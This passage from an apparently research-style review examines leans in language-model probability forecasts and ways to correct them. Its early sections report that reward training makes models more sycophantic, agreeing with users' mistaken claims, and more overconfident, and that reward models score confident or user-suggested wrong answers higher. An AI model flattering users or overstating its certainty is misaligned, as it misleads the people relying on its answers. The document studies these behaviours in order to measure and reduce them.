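Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing with the mistake by $e^{\beta d}$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose the model agreed 30% of the time at first. With $\beta = 1$, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 and it agrees 39% of the time. With $\beta = 4$, the odds grow by a factor of about 5 and it agrees 68% of the time, which is more often than the raters preferred agreement. If the model never agreed at first, the odds would stay at zero.

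Raters might prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. They may also prefer confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies in which raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and missed more factual errors in assertive answers. But according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), reward models scored plain statements above both emphatic and hedged ones, so the preference may be more against qualifying words of any kind than for confidence.

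#### Tests of reward models

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), to answers. Reward models consistently rated the same answer higher when it had a high confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five reward models, four of them recent, all scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it 24% to 63% of the time on questions they had judged correctly without the suggestion.

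The reward favours sycophancy on some prompts and discourages it on others. Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts in which the user was mistaken, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts, so the reward favoured correcting the user on most of them. Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the rest. This is nearly guaranteed, because selection tends to pick whichever kind of reply scores higher. But a model trained with the reward was also more sycophantic overall than before that training.

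A biased reward also doesn't always worsen calibration. Leng and colleagues found that models gave high confidence scores more often after reward training, but for Llama3-8B the calibration error fell in nine of 12 comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the error fell from 44% to 26% while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Error and accuracy add up to about 100% both before and after training, which suggests that the model was almost certain of its answers both times and that its calibration improved because it was right more often.

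The best causal evidence comes from experiments that change the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained the same small models on mathematics problems with different rewards. Qwen2.5-3B was overconfident when the reward counted only correct answers, and well calibrated when the reward also scored its stated confidence. A reward that ignores confidence can therefore be enough to leave a model overconfident, even without human raters who like confidence.

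Overconfidence can push an estimate toward either "yes" or "no", but when a model estimates whether its own answer is right, more confidence always means a higher number. The reward evidence therefore fits models' inflated estimates of their own success much better than it fits their forecasts of public events.

### Which explanation fits which lean?

| Lean | Best current explanation | What is still uncertain |
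|---|---|---|
| Toward whatever the question names | Post-training, with the direction depending on the company | Some base models already have it |
| Toward too much change | Text that covers events more than non-events | How uneven that coverage is |
| Toward good outcomes | None has good support | The base-versus-chat test can't detect it |
| Toward the user | Post-training that amplifies an existing response to opinions | How much comes from examples and how much from the reward |
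| Toward generous grades | Training before post-training, in one Qwen model | Whether chat-written text is responsible |
| Toward confidence in its own answers | Reward | How much was there before reward training |

No single source is likely to explain every model's lean. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". It also cites work by Tjuatja and colleagues in which nine models generally failed to reproduce human response biases, which suggests that models don't simply copy people's answering habits.

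Researchers could separate the explanations by training two copies of one base model on different news. One copy would train on more ordinary news, and the other on the same amount of news, rebalanced to cover events that didn't happen as fully as it covers events that did. Both copies would then train on the same example conversations. Finally, researchers would train two versions of each copy, one rewarded according to ordinary human ratings and the other according to how well its forecasts matched outcomes.

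Researchers would give every version the same resolved questions, in both wordings, covering good and bad outcomes and coming from hopeful and doubtful users. If text causes the lean toward change, the two copies should differ before post-training. If example conversations cause acquiescence or sycophancy, that lean should appear before the rewards differ. If human ratings cause it, only the versions trained on those ratings should develop it. For the base models, a few solved examples in the prompt would work better than instructions because they would reduce unreadable answers.

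A much easier test could help show whether reward models contribute to outcome optimism. For a bakery with a 52% chance of survival, a reward model could score two replies that are identical except that one forecasts 65% and the other 39%. Both forecasts are off by 13 points, so if the model consistently gave the higher forecast a better score across many such cases, that would suggest it rewards optimism. Repeating the test with the chance of closure would show whether it merely rewards higher numbers.

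## Can the leans be corrected?

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, and the most demanding is to train the model further. A user can also ask the question in reverse, average several answers, or adjust the numbers afterwards with a formula based on past outcomes. All of these change a model's answers, but the only way to tell whether the new answers are better is to compare them with outcomes.

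### Warning the model

Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%.

The scenarios are fictional and have no outcomes, so this isn't evidence of better forecasts. The warning cut the average error from 6.5 points to three if 43% of the events would really happen, but increased it from half a point to four if 50% would. A model that simply follows the warning will lower its estimates in both cases.

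Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the warning removed about a third of GPT-5.4's bias, because the drop of about 3.5 points is roughly a third of its Skew score of +10. But Skew adds the answers about success and failure, so it would fall by seven points if both answers fell by 3.5. The warning asked the model to lower one answer and raise the other, which would leave Skew unchanged if the two changes were equal in size.

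Warnings against extrapolation are easier to assess, because stock forecasts can be compared with actual returns. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Qwen3-32B, the model that extrapolated, forecast each stock's next monthly return from the previous twelve. Adding a paragraph that defined extrapolation and told the model to avoid it reduced the weight on the latest return from 0.394 to 0.234. Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" raised the weight to 0.430. Neither prompt made the forecasts useful. With or without these prompts, higher forecasts were associated with slightly lower actual returns, after adjusting for differences between companies and between months.

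Longer instructions can make a model's answers less rational. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), asking models to act as rational investors made their answers to questions about risk modestly more rational. Adding a four-step procedure for rational choice didn't help, and adding findings about human choices by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky cut rational answers by about 29%. The paper attributes the drop to information overload, but the findings may also have given the models a human pattern to copy.

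### Asking both ways

A user can ask for the chance of success ($s_+$) and, in a separate conversation, the chance of failure ($s_-$), then take the midpoint described earlier, the average of $s_+$ and $100 - s_-$. This removes acquiescence but leaves outcome optimism.

Sycophancy also remains when the model is asked about both success and failure, because a user's hopefulness raises its estimate of success and lowers its estimate of failure. Leaving the user's opinion out of the prompt is a more direct remedy.

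Results from Yuan and colleagues show how much this helps one real forecaster. Their GPT-5.1 system had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the reversed ones, although both sets were about the same events. If $B_+$ and $B_-$ are these two scores, and $G$ is the average squared gap between each pair's total and 100%, the averaged forecasts score

$$\frac{B_+ + B_-}{2} - \frac{G}{4} = \frac{0.152 + 0.176}{2} - \frac{0.047}{4} \approx 0.152.$$

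That is no better than asking the original question once. Asking it twice and averaging the answers would score about 0.146, judging by how much averaging ten runs helped.

The reversed questions did badly mainly because their answers were noisier. Averaging ten runs of each question removed 76% of the squared gap, which implies that noise caused about 85% of it. For noise to cause that much, the reversed answers must vary by about 17 points from run to run, compared with ten or eleven for the originals. The earlier estimate of almost half assumed that both answers were equally noisy.

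Without the noise, the totals would differ from 100% by only eight or nine points, so this system's average acquiescence can't be much more than four points per answer, which left the method little to remove. It should help more with models that have strong acquiescence, if they read the reversed question correctly. A model that overlooks the word "not" and answers 10% both times gets an average of 50%.

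Yuan and colleagues also adjusted whole groups of related forecasts by the smallest amount that made them consistent. This improved the Brier score by 2.8%.

### Averaging more answers

Averaging a model's repeated answers reduces noise but not a lean. Combining answers from several models reduces the lean only if some of them err in the opposite direction.

Similar models don't help much with the rest of the error either. If the errors of $n$ equally accurate models have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average, as a share of one model's variance, is

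$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between models. At that correlation, averaging even an unlimited number of models would leave 77% of the variance of a single model. When judges share a lean toward accepting work, a minority veto does better than a majority vote, but it relies on knowing the direction of the lean.

Averages also tend to be too cautious. If two forecasters each say 70% based on different evidence, someone who had seen all the evidence might say 80%, but the average is still 70%. The system in *AIA Forecaster* therefore averages several forecasts and pushes the result away from 50%. The largest improvements came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%.

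### Recalibrating with past outcomes

Recalibration fits the intercept and slope described earlier to resolved questions, then uses them to adjust new forecasts. For the Metaculus bots, the gain in Brier score was 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

The right correction depends on the kind of error. Suppose events a model forecasts at 30% happen 20% of the time. If the model leans toward "yes", the correction multiplies the odds of every forecast by 7/12. If the model hedges toward 50%, the correction multiplies the log-odds by about 1.64. Both turn 30% into 20%, but they give different results for most other forecasts.

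| Original forecast | Corrected for a lean toward "yes" | Corrected for hedging |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 3% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 37% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% | 80% |
| 90% | 84% | 97% |

Choosing the wrong correction can be worse than making none. If a model leans toward "yes", an event it puts at 70% might have a 58% chance. Compared with forecasting 58%, leaving the forecast at 70% adds about 0.015 to the expected Brier score, while raising it to 80% adds 0.050. Fitting both the intercept and the slope avoids having to guess which correction is right, but it requires many resolved questions, with both high and low forecasts.

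Even well-fitted recalibration adds no information about which events are more likely. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), recalibration cut calibration error by a factor of 5 to 11 for four untrained models and 1.3 to 3.1 for three trained ones. It hardly changed how well any of them ranked likely events above unlikely ones. After recalibration, a Qwen3 model was fairly well calibrated but had a Brier score of 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 50% every time.

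Fitting a separate offset for each source of questions, as in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, requires a penalty on large offsets. Without one, a source with ten resolved questions could get a large correction because of two surprises.

Users can also correct a lenient judge's pass rate using the rates at which it accepts valid and invalid work. But for the typical judge of feedback on student programs, each percentage point added to the pass rate raises the estimated share of valid work by nearly five points, so small errors in the assumed acceptance rates can change the estimate a lot.

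#### When the model changes

A correction fitted to one model can do harm when applied to its replacement. Suppose the correction lowers every forecast by $d$, and the new model leans upward by $b$. The squared lean changes from $b^2$ to $(b-d)^2$, so the correction helps only if $b$ is more than half of $d$.

If the Metaculus improvement came entirely from removing a lean of about 13 points, the same correction would hurt any later model that leaned upward by less than about six points. For a model with no lean, the correction would worsen the Brier score by 0.016, as much as it improved the old model's score.

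How a user combines the answers also matters. Yuan and colleagues borrowed a fixed correction from *AIA Forecaster* that turns 70% into 81%, and it made their GPT-5.1 forecasts slightly worse. *AIA Forecaster* had applied the correction to averages, but they applied it to single forecasts, some of which were already too extreme because of noise. This may be only part of the explanation, since the two systems also differed in other ways.

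### Training against extrapolation

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* also reports an attempt to change Qwen3-32B itself. The researchers kept its original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, usually less than 1% of the total, for a few hundred dollars.

The researchers first used artificial series of numbers, for which they could calculate the best possible forecast. Before training, when the model raised its forecast by 10 units after seeing a new number, the next value fell short of the new forecast by about 2.6 to 4.6 units, depending on the series. They then trained the model on about 30,000 examples with the best possible forecast as the answer. After training, the shortfall on new series was at most 0.7 units and no longer statistically significant.

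For shares, the researchers trained the model on the actual returns that followed each twelve-month history. They used data from 2001 to 2011 for training, 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop, and 2016 to 2024 for testing. The effect of the latest month's return on the forecast went from +0.394 to −0.120, so a higher return in that month now lowered the forecast instead of raising it. Higher forecasts now went with higher actual returns, which no prompt had achieved. The change carried over to later years, though only for the same task.

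But the model now overestimated reversals. In the test data, each extra point of return in one month was followed by a return only 0.048 points lower the next month, less than half the effect the trained model predicted.

Training against extrapolation also made the average forecast much too optimistic. It rose from 1.1% a month to 2.9%, while the stocks earned 1.1%. Compounded over a year, that is a forecast gain of about 41% against an actual gain of about 14%. The measure of extrapolation can't detect this error because it compares stocks within the same month and ignores their average.

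### Training on forecast scores

Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on the outcomes of news events instead of on model answers. The model made eight forecasts for each training question, and the training favoured those that scored above the average of the eight. The researchers trained a separate version with each of five scoring rules and tested each one on questions kept out of training.

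Under all five rules, a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability, but the rules penalize errors differently. If an event happens, the logarithmic rule penalizes a forecast of 1% twice as much as a forecast of 10%, while the Brier rule penalizes it only about a fifth more. The spherical rule is also smooth. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 50%.

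The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186 and a calibration error of 0.110. The last three columns show how much of each version's improvement came from each component of the bias-information-noise model, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means that the component got worse.

| Training rule | Brier score | Calibration error | From less bias | From less noise | From more information |
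|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 6.4% | −0.4% | 2.2% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 6.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% |

All five versions improved on the new questions, and reduced bias accounted for more than half of the estimated gain in each. The trained versions also gave many more low probabilities, which suggests the original model's forecasts were too high. Some of this apparent bias may have been hedging, which the method can wrongly count as upward bias when most questions resolve "no".

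Recalibration might achieve much of the reduction in bias for far less money, but it can't add the extra information, which was greatest in the versions trained with the Brier and Beta(8,8) rules.

The small differences in accuracy between rules are unreliable. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with the logarithmic and Brier rules, the logarithmic versions had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662). The rules differed more reliably in how they improved the forecasts. The logarithmic rule again did more to reduce bias and noise, and the Brier rule did more to add information.

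It is also unclear how far the gains would extend beyond this kind of question. About 27% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes". A model that had partly learned to expect few "yes" answers would do well on that test but forecast too low on a set where half the answers were "yes".

### Training a second model to revise forecasts

Yuan and colleagues left their GPT-5.1 forecaster unchanged and trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise its forecasts. For each question, the smaller model received the original forecast and about six forecasts on related questions, including the reverse of the original question, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning for each. The training rewarded accuracy and consistency and discouraged large changes.

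On questions published after the training period, the Brier score improved by 9.3%. On the reversed questions, it improved from 0.176 to 0.141. Asking GPT-5.1 itself to make the forecasts consistent, without training, worsened the score on the original questions by 4.0%.

The improvement didn't depend on consistency. The gain was 9.7% without the reward for consistency, and 8.9% when ten runs of the same question replaced the related questions. It was only 2.7% without GPT-5.1's reasoning. The second model seems to have learned to judge the arguments behind a forecast, which a formula for adjusting the number can't do. But a plain average of ten answers improved the score by 6.6%, and the second model's advantage over that could be due to chance.
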